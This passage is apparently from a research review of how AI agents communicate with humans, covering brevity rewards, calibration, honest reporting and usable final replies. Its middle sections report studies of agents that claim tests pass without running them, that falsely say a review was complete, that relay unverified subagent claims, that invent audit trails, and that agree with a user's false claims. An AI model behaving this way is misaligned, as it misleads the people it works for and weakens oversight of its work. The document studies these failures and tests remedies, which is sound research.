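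The researchers tested the trained model, based on Gemma-3-12B, with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams. Listeners in any such game get faster as they learn the pictures, so the comparison with other models is more convincing. On the last repetition, the same people responded significantly faster to this model than to models that had not learned to shorten their messages. Part of this difference arises because shorter messages take less time to read. For photographs, listeners expressed no clear preference between the models, so the difference in speed may have been too small for them to care about.

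Vaduguru and colleagues also trained models on each half of the reward separately. The model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. Rewarding only brevity kept messages short, but a simulated listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to the level of guessing. In that version, the program ranked the shorter of two descriptions higher even if only the longer one had worked, so a model can earn the reward by leaving out the words that tell the pictures apart.

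Combining a measure of success with a penalty for length works in this game because success is easy to define, since the listener either picks the right picture or doesn't. In most joint work, a measure of success covers only some of what a person cares about, and a penalty for length rewards the model for leaving out anything the measure doesn't cover. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that quickly persuades someone to buy a product by withholding important information about it. If the seller counts each sale as a success, this model scores well on both success and brevity.

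*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that scores a reply by what happens afterwards. A simulation continues the conversation from that point, and a scoring function rates the whole conversation against the person's goal. In simplified form, the reward is

reward(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation | goal)

where R is the score of a complete conversation. Training then favours replies that lead to better conversations.

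Suppose someone asks for help with a talk. A full draft that assumes the wrong audience may take her four more messages to correct, even if it looks like the most helpful reply. A shorter reply with an outline and one stated assumption ("I have assumed ten minutes for non-specialists") might lead to a good draft in two messages. If R takes her effort into account, the shorter reply gets the higher reward. The full draft might get the higher reward in another conversation, so the method does not inherently favour short or long replies. Like the methods that train models to ask questions, it depends on how realistic the simulated person is.

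### When a short message loses the fact that matters

A message can also be too short however carefully it is worded. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example with two agents. One knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and the other knows which type the shop delivered. Each type is equally likely in both cases. If each agent reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both will honestly say 50% whatever they have seen, and the two reports together won't help them learn whether the connectors match. If they tell each other the types instead, they will know.

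Chu and Shen measure such a loss with entropy. Here Y is the outcome that matters, S is what everyone already knows, P stands for the agents' estimates, and U is all the evidence behind them:

information lost = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the estimates, and the second is what would remain if she read all the evidence. With the connectors, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the estimates leave out everything she could have learned from the evidence.

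In a fuller version, the delivered product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Estimates alone gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases (73%), while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. The estimates did barely better than always answering "not compatible", which would be right about 72% of the time because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible.

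Sometimes estimates are enough. Suppose two sensors, each right 70% of the time, both indicate that a machine is faulty, and their errors are independent. If a fault was as likely as not beforehand, each reading gives odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%, which is the same answer the raw readings give. A summary is enough here because each sensor's evidence can be weighed separately, whereas in the connector case one agent's fact is uninformative until it is combined with the other's.

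An agent that reports to a person often does not know what other information she has. "The part will probably fit" is useless to a manager who heard this morning that the customer has changed the order. "We received type B" is shorter, and she can check it against what she knows. When a conclusion depends on facts the person may know, the agent should give her its observation as well as its conclusion.

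An agent can also find out what is relevant before it sends anything. Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual of 16 or 64 error codes and another agent the code to look up, and limited what they could send to 64 tokens. The pair answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, and all 100 when the second agent sent its code first. Even complete information can be hard to use. In a further test, a program compressed a manual of 1,024 entries into digits and letters that fitted into 256 tokens. The model that received it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and needed a larger allowance for reasoning to get all 25. These were artificial tasks between models, and a person probably could not have used the compressed manual.

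### What to count instead of words

A length limit can't replace the maxim of quantity, because how much an agent should say depends on what its human partner already knows. Seventy words may be reasonable for describing a strange shape she has never seen, but far too many the second time. "There is a 50% chance of a match" and "we received type B" are both short, but only one of them helps. In the block-building game, too, message length was a poor predictor of whether the next move would fail. A limit may not reduce the total number of words either. GPT-5 needed fewer turns than people did but wrote far more in each, so a cap on each message might only have made it send more messages. A limit still makes sense when the screen is small or the partner has asked for short messages, and it is easy to write into a prompt and check.

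A better measure would start from the agent's private context and the partner's next decision. For each message, a rater with access to the agent's records could count three things:

- facts that she lacked and that could change her decision, and that the message gave her;
- facts of the same kind that it left out;
- statements that repeated what she already knew or had no bearing on the decision.

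Peng and colleagues' figure for redundant sharing is close to the third count. Their program could calculate this figure because it had a record of every rule and who had shared it. In ordinary work, raters would have to infer from the conversation what the partner knew, and they would sometimes disagree. The counts also treat all facts as equally important, so an evaluator should measure the partner's total effort to finish the job too, including time spent reading, asking follow-up questions and undoing mistakes.

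An agent can decide whether to include a detail by the same expected-loss rule that applies to questions. Suppose it is considering a 20-word sentence about a supplier's change of connector. At 240 words a minute, its partner would read the sentence in five seconds. If she needs the fact and doesn't have it, she will lose two minutes finding it out later. The sentence is worth including if the chance that she needs the fact and doesn't have it is more than 5 in 120, or about 4%. Once she has replied that she knows about the change, that chance is close to zero, and the agent should leave the sentence out of its next update.

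## Truthful claims about the facts, the agent's certainty and its own work

A sentence about a supplier changing its connector is worth five seconds of reading only if it is true. The maxim of quality requires an agent to be truthful about the facts, its own certainty and its own work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges the wrong sales tax.

- The agent should say what is true. If the shop rounds tax to the nearest cent, the agent should not write that it rounds down.
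- It should express no more confidence than its evidence allows. After looking at one faulty order, it can call the tax table a likely cause but not the certain one.
- It should report its own work accurately. If it changed the code and never ran the tests, it should not write that the tests pass.

An agent can make a true claim about the facts and still mislead people about its own work. If it tells a developer that the tests pass without having run them, the claim might be true by luck, but the developer will think that the agent ran them.

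### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it agrees with the facts and honest if it agrees with what the speaker believes, so it can be one without the other. An agent that quotes a price from an outdated list, believing it to be current, is honest but wrong. If an agent believes that the tests failed but reports that they passed, its report is dishonest, though it would be truthful if the tests had in fact passed.

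An evaluator cannot tell from the text alone whether a false statement is a mistake or a lie, because the wording can be the same in both cases. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as a comparison of the model's answers under different conditions.

An agent's claims can be checked against the record of its work, a test that falls between checking truthfulness and checking honesty. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, say that an agent overclaims when its final reply contradicts evidence in its own context, for instance by claiming to have read a file that it never opened. The agent then had the evidence to get it right, but it didn't necessarily misreport knowingly, since it may have lost track after hundreds of steps. The partner is misinformed either way, but the agent's developer needs to know which it was. Better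 record-keeping could fix a mistake, while dishonesty would call for a change in what training rewards.

### How much confidence the evidence allows

An agent is calibrated if the claims it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Suppose it diagnoses 20 faults and says each time that it is 90% sure. It is calibrated if 18 of the diagnoses are right. With only 12 right, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

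Overconfidence can lead the partner to skip a check that would save her time. Suppose checking a diagnosis takes her 5 minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes 30. If she believes a diagnosis is 90% likely to be right, she expects to lose 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes by skipping the check, so she skips it. The real figure is 60%, so she loses an average of 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes. If a check always catches a wrong diagnosis, checking would have saved her an average of 7 minutes per fault, or 140 minutes over the 20 faults.

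Calibration alone doesn't make an agent's confidence useful. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which of its diagnoses to check. If an equally accurate agent says "95%" for half of its diagnoses and "25%" for the rest, and is right at those rates, the user can see that the 25% group most needs checking.

Nobody can judge calibration from a single message, because one in ten claims made at 90% should be wrong. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to measure something related from wording alone. The framework, published in April, compares the rhetorical force of a text with the signs that its author has evidence. It counts three kinds of marker:

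- rhetorical devices, such as three parallel phrases in a row or a question that expects no answer;
- genuine markers of evidence or uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest";
- performed hesitancy, meaning words that sound uncertain without tying the doubt to any evidence.

The main score is

divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

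A text of 100 sentences with 20 devices, 10 performed hesitations and 25 genuine markers would score 0.2 × 0.1 / 1.25 = 0.016. A second score divides genuine markers by performed hesitations, with 1 added to the denominator. A third measures how evenly the devices are spread, on the theory that experts save them for the points they need to make forcefully.

Bakhshi applied these measures to 225 argumentative essays, 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models.

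| Average | Experts | Other writers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Parallel triplets per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Evenness of devices (1 = perfectly even) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The four models used empty hedges twice as often as people did, with no significant differences among the models. They also used more markers of genuine uncertainty than the non-experts did, so the essays are better evidence that models hedge uninformatively than that they sound too sure.

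More fundamentally, the main score is a poor test of overconfidence because it multiplies by performed hesitancy. A text with none scores zero, however thin its evidence, so "All tests pass" would score zero even if the agent had run no tests. The added 1 also makes genuine markers count for so little that raising them from the non-experts' level to the experts' would lower a text's score by only about 8%. No step compares a claim with the facts, and a language model labelled the markers without a formal check against human labels. The prompts had also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have changed how much they hedged.

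The distinction between the two kinds of hedge is more useful to a developer than the score. A hedge should name its reason, as in "two days of records are missing". Engineers at the company Westermo had a similar preference when they tried agents' reports on failed overnight tests. They found the agents' confidence values hard to interpret, but valued the log evidence even when they rejected a report's diagnosis (*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, 2026).

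### Reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents admit to leaving work undone. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Each collection was short enough for the model to take in all at once. A program then checked which files' contents had reached the agent. It counted a file as covered if the agent had received at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

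Even by this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model judged the final reply's statements about coverage. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the last column shows how many the replies failed to report.

| Review and reply | Share of runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 35.9% | 58.2% |
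| Incomplete, with no mention of the gap | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Four in five incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to find. These runs would rank last if scored on the task alone, but their human partners would know to look again, unlike the partners of agents that falsely claimed a complete review.

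The researchers chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these percentages don't show how often it occurs in everyday work.

Developers have begun to look for the same fault. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which are the reports published with the models. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Subagents are helpers to which an agent delegates parts of a job. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

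The warning about subagents fits the results of an experiment by Smyth and colleagues, who either required six models to delegate or forbade them to. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100% of replies, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. Perhaps the main agent treats a subagent's summary as evidence that the work is finished.

### Reports from real programming sessions

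Developers catch some false reports. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, typically by claiming success too early.

That figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, and it leaves out every false report that the developer believed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems of all kinds became rarer per message. But the growth was not significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Misreporting was more common in command-line sessions (27% of episodes against 20%), which made up more of the later data, so the growth may partly reflect a change in which tools people were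 using.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions in about 5,100 sessions, and found that these reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. This low figure doesn't show that the reports left out anything their readers needed. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence like "I updated all the tax rules" would count as one action even if it accurately summed up thirty. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a typical report could not have covered more than about 7%. A report that follows the maxim of quantity would also leave out most actions.

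One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log showed only inspection steps. Both agents reported a result without taking the action that would have produced or confirmed it.

The study gives no reliable rate for such claims. A language model judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but it agreed poorly with a person who checked 99 of them (kappa 0.185), and the researchers draw no conclusion from the figure. In most of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the person rejected.

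Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that when an agent has departed from its original plan, its report drifts towards that plan. This would be a serious fault, but part of the result follows from how they score reports. The score is how much of the report's sequence of actions appears in the plan, minus how much appears in the log. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The score can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, which guarantees some correlation between the score and such departures.

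### Progress reports during the work

An agent may also have to report its progress before it finishes a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models serve simulated telecom customers and end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program determined the correct label from the state of the customer's account and device.

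GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled their stage of the task correctly at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but only 6 to 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the task as complete too early. After the researchers removed some formatting that hid its labels, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it tended to describe finished work as unfinished.

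In a second test with scripted conversations, the models often left out the label or took the next action instead of reporting. Omitting the label fails to inform the partner, but it is not a false claim. Reminders helped only slightly, by at most 9.3 percentage points, while six of seven models had gaps of 29 to 89 points between unfinished and finished tasks. Stating the true stage in the prompt did not generally close the gap either, so not knowing the stage cannot fully explain it.

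The rate of false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The agents may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over. A partner who reads the word as "the problem is solved" would still be misled, so an agent should say what remains and who has to do it.

### Agreeing with a partner who is wrong

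The false claim may also come from the person the agent is working with. Suppose a shop manager writes, "Our refund window is 60 days, right?", and the agent has just read a policy that gives 30. If the agent replies, "Yes, 60 days", it contradicts its own evidence and fails the purpose of the conversation, which is to give customers the right refunds. The reply still looks cooperative because it is short, relevant, clear and polite, and the conversation carries on smoothly.

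Agreement can do more harm than silence. The manager knows that the agent can see the policy, so she will take "yes" to mean that the policy supports her. Her mistaken belief then seems to have two sources, and it becomes part of the common ground for the rest of the conversation. She may also know something that the agent doesn't, so a better reply is "The policy I have says 30 days. Has it changed?" The agent should change its answer if she produces a newer policy, but not just because she repeats herself.

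An agent can accept a false claim even when nobody pressures it to. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's imprecise description of a device when they could have checked it with a diagnostic tool.

In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested what happens when a user attacks the grounds of a model's position. Their 90 questions cover facts, ethics, safety, social norms and the model's description of itself. In one, the user first asks the model whether its commitment to avoiding harm is reasonable. The user then cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that such commitments are stories constructed after the fact, and asks whether this changes the model's view. GPT-4o compared the model's two answers and scored the shift as none, partial or full.

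Models shifted on between 23.3% (Nemotron 3 Super 120B) and 86.7% (Ministral 8B) of questions. Most shifts were partial, and no model shifted fully on more than 12.2% of questions. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.51), mainly because it is hard to tell a partial shift from no shift.

These results are weaker evidence about truthfulness than they seem. The benchmark measures movement away from a model's first answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Only 20 of the 90 questions are factual, and on a question about its own values, a model that becomes less certain may be moving closer to the truth. Au and Noronha cite an earlier benchmark, SycEval, that tests mathematics, science and common sense, where answers can be checked. Models gave in in 58% of its cases, but that figure includes shifts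 both towards and away from the right answer.

### What the remedies changed

The table gives the effect of each remedy on the accuracy of what agents said and on the task itself.

| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| State what a reply must contain | Errors and omissions fell from 1.41 to 1.07 per reply | Not measured |
| Tell the agent that the reader has not seen its work | From 1.41 to 1.34 | Not measured |
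| Have a second model rewrite the reply, using the work record | From 1.41 to 1.13 | Not measured |
| Remind the agent to report its progress | At most 9.3 points more correct behaviour | Not measured |
| Require subagents | No fewer misleading replies among incomplete reviews | More reviews covered every file |
| Tell the model to keep to positions based on evidence | Fewer shifts under pressure, though this varied by model | No task to measure |

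The first three rows come from Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*. They stopped agents at 256 points in research and business projects and had each reply written several times from the same work. The most effective prompt asked for an answer to the latest message, what the agent did, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and definitions of unfamiliar names. A language model compared each reply with the work record. By its count, the prompt reduced statements that the record contradicted or did not contain from 0.73 to 0.53 per reply, and missing key results from 0.68 to 0.54.

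None of these requirements is an instruction to be truthful. Asking where the evidence is may have made the agents look for it, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the different requirements. The gain was also measured using only one model's counts. People compared the original replies with the rewrites without seeing the work record, so they could judge whether a reply was usable but not whether it was accurate. Even with the best prompt, there was about one error for every two replies.

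Requiring progress reports may also interfere with the work. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, some agents had to mark the end of a task with a label, and their completion rate was 13.0 points lower than that of agents that stopped when they had no more actions to take. The two groups also had different instructions, so the cause is uncertain. In 22.7% of the runs that required a label, the session ended because the label was missing.

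There is less evidence on training. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. They give no figure for the reduction or for any effect on task success. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training therefore did not solve the problem for long reviews, but it may still have helped, since nobody compared the same model with and without it.

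The remaining option is to check the report against the record before the partner sees it. Hasan and Biswas recommend this, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), and so do Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who check claims about actions differently from claims about results. A program would check "I edited the tax table" by looking for the edit, but to check "all tests pass" it would have to find the command that ran the tests and read the outcome. An interface could then flag any reported result that no action had confirmed.

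The check has to use the log itself, because an agent can also invent its evidence. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes a reply that read like an audit trail, although the agent had not done the work and did not have permission to use the tools for it. A program can easily find a file name in a log, but deciding whether an action supports a loosely worded claim is harder to automate, as the lenient model in the study of programming sessions showed. A check could improve the work as well as the report if it sent the agent back to run the missing tests. Jiang and colleagues held the work fixed, so their rewriting model could correct a false claim about tests but could not run them.

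## Final replies that the human can understand and use

After a long task, the agent's final message is often the only part of the work that its human partner reads. A message that matches the agent's log in every detail can still be useless to a partner who has never seen the log. If she can't follow it, she has to ask again or search the agent's files for the result.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) listed twelve difficulties in building common ground between people and agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. Five of them concern what an agent needs to tell its user, such as whether it has achieved her goal and what side effects it has caused. They also noted that a user needs enough information to check the agent's work, but that too much detail will overwhelm her.

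In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with GPT-4o agents on travel plans, surveys of related research and data analysis. The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the 150 sessions. That figure includes seven kinds of failure, only one of which is an inadequate summary after the agent has acted. Every session still produced a result because the people made sure the task got done, so a measure of task completion would have missed these failures.

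In August 2026, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* reported that the field still judged agents' communication by anecdotes of user frustration because it lacked benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues built a measure of whether an agent's partner can understand and use its reply, and also tested ways to make replies more accurate.

### Three tests of a usable reply

Jiang and colleagues judge each reply against what the partner has seen: her own messages, the files she provided and the agent's earlier replies. Everything else the agent read or wrote is its private context. A usable reply passes three tests.

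- **She can interpret it from what she has seen.** This is a form of the maxim of manner, because whether an expression is obscure depends on who reads it.
- **It is in her language.** This also belongs to manner.
- **It answers her request.** Jiang and colleagues connect this test with quantity, since a list of changes that leaves out the result gives her less than she needs. A reply that answers some other question would also violate relation.

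None of the tests covers quality. A false reply can pass all three, which is why the researchers count errors and omissions separately.

In one published case, the human partner wanted a small language model to answer questions about long documents nearly as well as a large one. She asked the agent, Claude Opus 5, to survey the area and suggest a few directions. The agent made 41 tool calls, including 22 runs of a simulated study. It then reported that it had tried the setting "reader_size: 70B" without effect, that a search technique did worse on legal texts ("exactly R07's stated failure mode"), and that another result refined R09.

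R07 and R09 are a literature index's identifiers for two papers it had returned to the agent, and the setting appears in the agent's own notes. The partner had seen none of this, so she could not tell which papers the agent meant or what it had tried to set. Titles would have been enough to identify the papers. The setting may matter more, because it probably means that the agent tried and failed to include a large model in its study. The partner wanted to come close to a large model's quality, so she needed to know if the agent had no large model to compare the small one with.

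### How the reader model finds what is missing

Jiang and colleagues use an LLM judge, which they call the reader model, to apply the tests to hundreds of replies. It runs on Gemini 3 Flash and stands in for a partner who knows her own field but has not seen the agent's work.

1. The reader model receives the conversation and files that the partner has seen, together with the new reply. It lists the questions she would need answered to understand the reply, and ties each one to the words that raise it. A question can ask for a definition, for what an expression refers to, or for background. The prompt tells the model not to ask for further detail.
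2. A program adds a question about every identifier that appears in both the reply and the private context but nowhere in what the partner has seen. It removes questions about file names, since she can open the files.
3. In a second call, the model looks for an answer near the words in question, then in the rest of the reply, then in the earlier conversation and files. It has to quote the passage that contains the answer. A question without a quoted answer marks an information gap.
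4. The first call also picks out the sentence that best answers the partner's latest request, if there is one. A program identifies the reply's language from its script, which is enough to tell Chinese from English.

A reply fails if it has even one gap, is in the wrong language or leaves the request unanswered. In the case above, the reader model recorded three gaps because it could not determine what "reader_size: 70B" refers to or which papers R07 and R09 are.

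Five annotators with different research backgrounds then labelled 300 replies. They read each collaboration from the beginning and saw only what the partner would have seen. The reader model agreed with the majority on 82% of the replies (kappa 0.60). When Jiang and colleagues compared each annotator with the other four in the same way, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, so the model is about as reliable as one of these annotators.

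It is too strict more often than it is too lenient. It failed 171 of the 191 replies that the majority of annotators failed, but also 34 of the 109 that the majority could use. For 32% of the gaps it found, no annotator had marked the words in question.

### How often replies fail

Jiang and colleagues had eight models work on four projects, two in research and two in business. In each collaboration, a scripted partner sent 15 messages over three sessions, and the system prompt did not mention who would read the replies. Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed. The table shows failure rates by the number of rounds of tool use before the reply.

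| Model | All replies | No tool use | 1–2 rounds | 3 or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 67% | 56% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 43% | 58% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 43% | 42% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 56% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 63% | 37% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 39% | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 20% | 24% | 54% |
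| All models | 54% | 48% | 40% | 70% |

Replies after long work failed most often, and a partner depends on these replies most. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used tools the most and also failed the most, which raises the 70% figure, but weighting every model equally lowers it only to 67%.

The amount of work does not fully explain the difference between the models either, since Claude Opus 5 failed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in every column. Reply length also does not fully explain it, since the median reply had 2,645 characters for Claude Opus 5 and 2,552 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

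The exact rates are uncertain because the reader model is strict. If its error rates here were the same as on the 300 labelled replies, a majority of annotators would fail about 39% of the 480 replies. A later test on 83 ordinary replies suggests a higher figure, since annotators failed 52% of them on average and the reader model failed 51%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 30% failure rate should be treated with the most caution, because the reader model also failed 31% of the replies that most annotators could use. Eight of its 18 failed replies left an established technical term unexplained, which an expert might not have minded. Seven did not answer the request. Those seven failures are more certain, because the reader model agreed with the annotators' majority on whether the reply answered the request for 290 of the 300 labelled replies.

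### Where the unfamiliar names come from

Most failed replies used names that meant something only to the agent. A reply can appear in several rows of this table.

| Problem | Example | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to something the partner has not seen | "R03" | 46.1% |
| Label that the agent coined | "crn_hierbm25_L" | 42.2% |
| Request not answered | A list of changes without the result | 28.3% |
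| Established term left unexplained | "CUPED adjustment" | 23.6% |
| Wrong language | A reply in English to someone writing in Chinese | 6.6% |
| Missing background | Two scores compared without the sample size | 1.6% |

In 128 of the 222 replies with a gap, the first gap was in the first third of the text, so the partner would get stuck before she reached most of the content.

Jiang and colleagues searched the agents' records for the first use of each of the 198 coined labels. Of these, 24% first appeared in a file that the agent had written, 6% in its instructions to a tool, and 23% in project memory, which consists of the agent's documents from earlier sessions. The agent had therefore written down more than half of the labels before it wrote the reply. A name that was convenient in the agent's notes can appear in a report days later, when nothing in the conversation explains it.

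The experiment's design probably encouraged this. Every agent's system prompt included an instruction to keep a running file of notes, and each new session loaded the agent's documents. But developers give real agents notes and memory too, and an agent can keep notes without putting its labels in a reply. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same instructions, and none of its failed replies contained a coined label.

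### A reminder about the partner and a list of requirements

The researchers compared ways to prevent these failures at the same 256 points where they had counted errors and omissions, again keeping the agents' work fixed.

The simplest remedy was a system prompt notice that the user had seen only her own messages and the agent's earlier replies. Another remedy repeated this information in a message just before the reply and added the requirements that also made replies more accurate, such as putting the answer first, stating the next step and defining unfamiliar names.

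In other versions, the model wrote the reply in a new conversation, either from the full record or from a list of results that it had extracted. In another version, a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrote the original reply under the same requirements and could consult the work record.

| Method | Failed replies | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
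| Notice | 50% | 1.34 |
| Requirements | 43% | 1.07 |
| New conversation with the record | 47% | 1.37 |
| New conversation with a list of results | 49% | 1.45 |
| New conversation with the record and requirements | 42% | 1.16 |
| Rewrite by a second model | 36% | 1.13 |

The notice made no significant difference on average. Claude Opus 5 failed more often with it (84% against 72%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed less often (44% against 66%), but with 32 replies per model, either change could be due to chance. The requirements lowered the failure rate by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 17) and helped seven of the eight models.

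A likely reason is that the notice gives a fact about the partner, and the agent has to work out what follows from it. The agent would have to notice that "R07" came from a search and not from her, which is hard because names from both sources are in the same context and it has used this one for dozens of steps. Jiang and colleagues point out that people find this hard too. They also cite Christian and Mazor (2026), who found that telling a model to ignore something it has seen does not remove the effect on its judgements.

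The requirements reduce how much an agent has to consider what its partner knows. It can put the answer first and state the next step without doing so. It still has to recognise names its partner won't know, but it now has an instruction for handling them. Part of the gain may also have come from requirements unrelated to the partner's perspective.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. The notice was at the start of the agent's context, while the requirements arrived just before it wrote the reply. A fair comparison would also put the notice just before the reply. The new conversations do not settle the question, because the model still received the record or its own list of results, which could include the private names.

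Developers have reached similar instructions through practice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls the model can write dense shorthand and refer to thinking that the user never saw. The suggested prompt explains the reader's position and gives specific rules, such as opening with the outcome and dropping labels the model made up earlier. Anthropic gives no figures for this prompt, so the document is better evidence that the fault occurs than that the prompt fixes it.

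Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling a model what to do instead of what to avoid, which fits the success of the requirements. It also says that explaining the reason for an instruction helps. The failure of the notice doesn't contradict this, because the notice contained a reason but no instruction.

A general request for brevity could make matters worse, because "R07" is shorter than a paper's title. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests such a request because the model's replies run long. The Fable 5 guide handles the conflict between quantity and manner more carefully. It tells the model to shorten replies by omitting details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and to choose clarity over brevity if it can't have both.

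What the partner has seen also depends on the interface. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of the guide to a later model, warns that if a product hides tool output, the model may run a command to "show" the user something that never appears on her screen. The developer should tell the agent what the product hides, so that it puts anything she needs in the reply. The English edition, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, describes final messages that cover only the last step of a task. Such a message might define every name and still omit most of the result.

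### Rewriting the reply

Rewriting cut the failure rate by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 24). In one case, Claude Opus 5 had written that "read_file truncates at ~8k characters", and the second model replaced the tool's name with "the file-viewing tool". The second model could also look up an identifier in the record and replace it with the content it referred to.

Rewriting may work better than adding requirements because an undefined name is easier to spot in a finished draft than to avoid while writing. But Jiang and colleagues did not report testing this difference directly, and the model that rewrote the draft was usually different from the agent that wrote it. Having each agent revise its own draft would show whether the gain comes from having a draft to revise or from using a different model.

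The checking model found that errors fell from 0.73 to 0.54 per reply after the rewrite and omissions fell from 0.68 to 0.59, even though rewriting can introduce new mistakes.

The requirements that guided the rewriting closely match the reader model's criteria, so a better score might only have shown that the rewrites fit those criteria. To check this, the researchers had five people judge the original and rewritten replies at 83 points. Each annotator saw one version per point and did not know that there were two. On average, 52% of annotators failed an original reply and 32% failed its rewrite. This improvement was larger than the one in the reader model's scores (51% to 37%). The researchers did not run this check on the requirements message alone.

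A developer who controls the agent's prompt can start with the message, because that needs no extra model call. A second model is useful when the prompt is fixed or the reply already exists. Nobody has tested the two together.

Another approach is to write several replies and keep a good one. With the requirements, the reader model accepted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's first reply at 52% of 100 points, and at least one of 16 replies at 97%. Without the requirements, in Qwen's ordinary working context, the rates were 36% and 81%.

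The figures for 16 attempts are probably too high, because the reader model wrongly passed about 10% of the replies that most annotators failed. If 16 unusable replies each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass more than 80% of the time. The real chance is lower, since the mistakes are unlikely to be independent and a reply had to pass twice. Still, a developer who selects replies this way should have people check the ones the model picks.

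### What a failed reply costs

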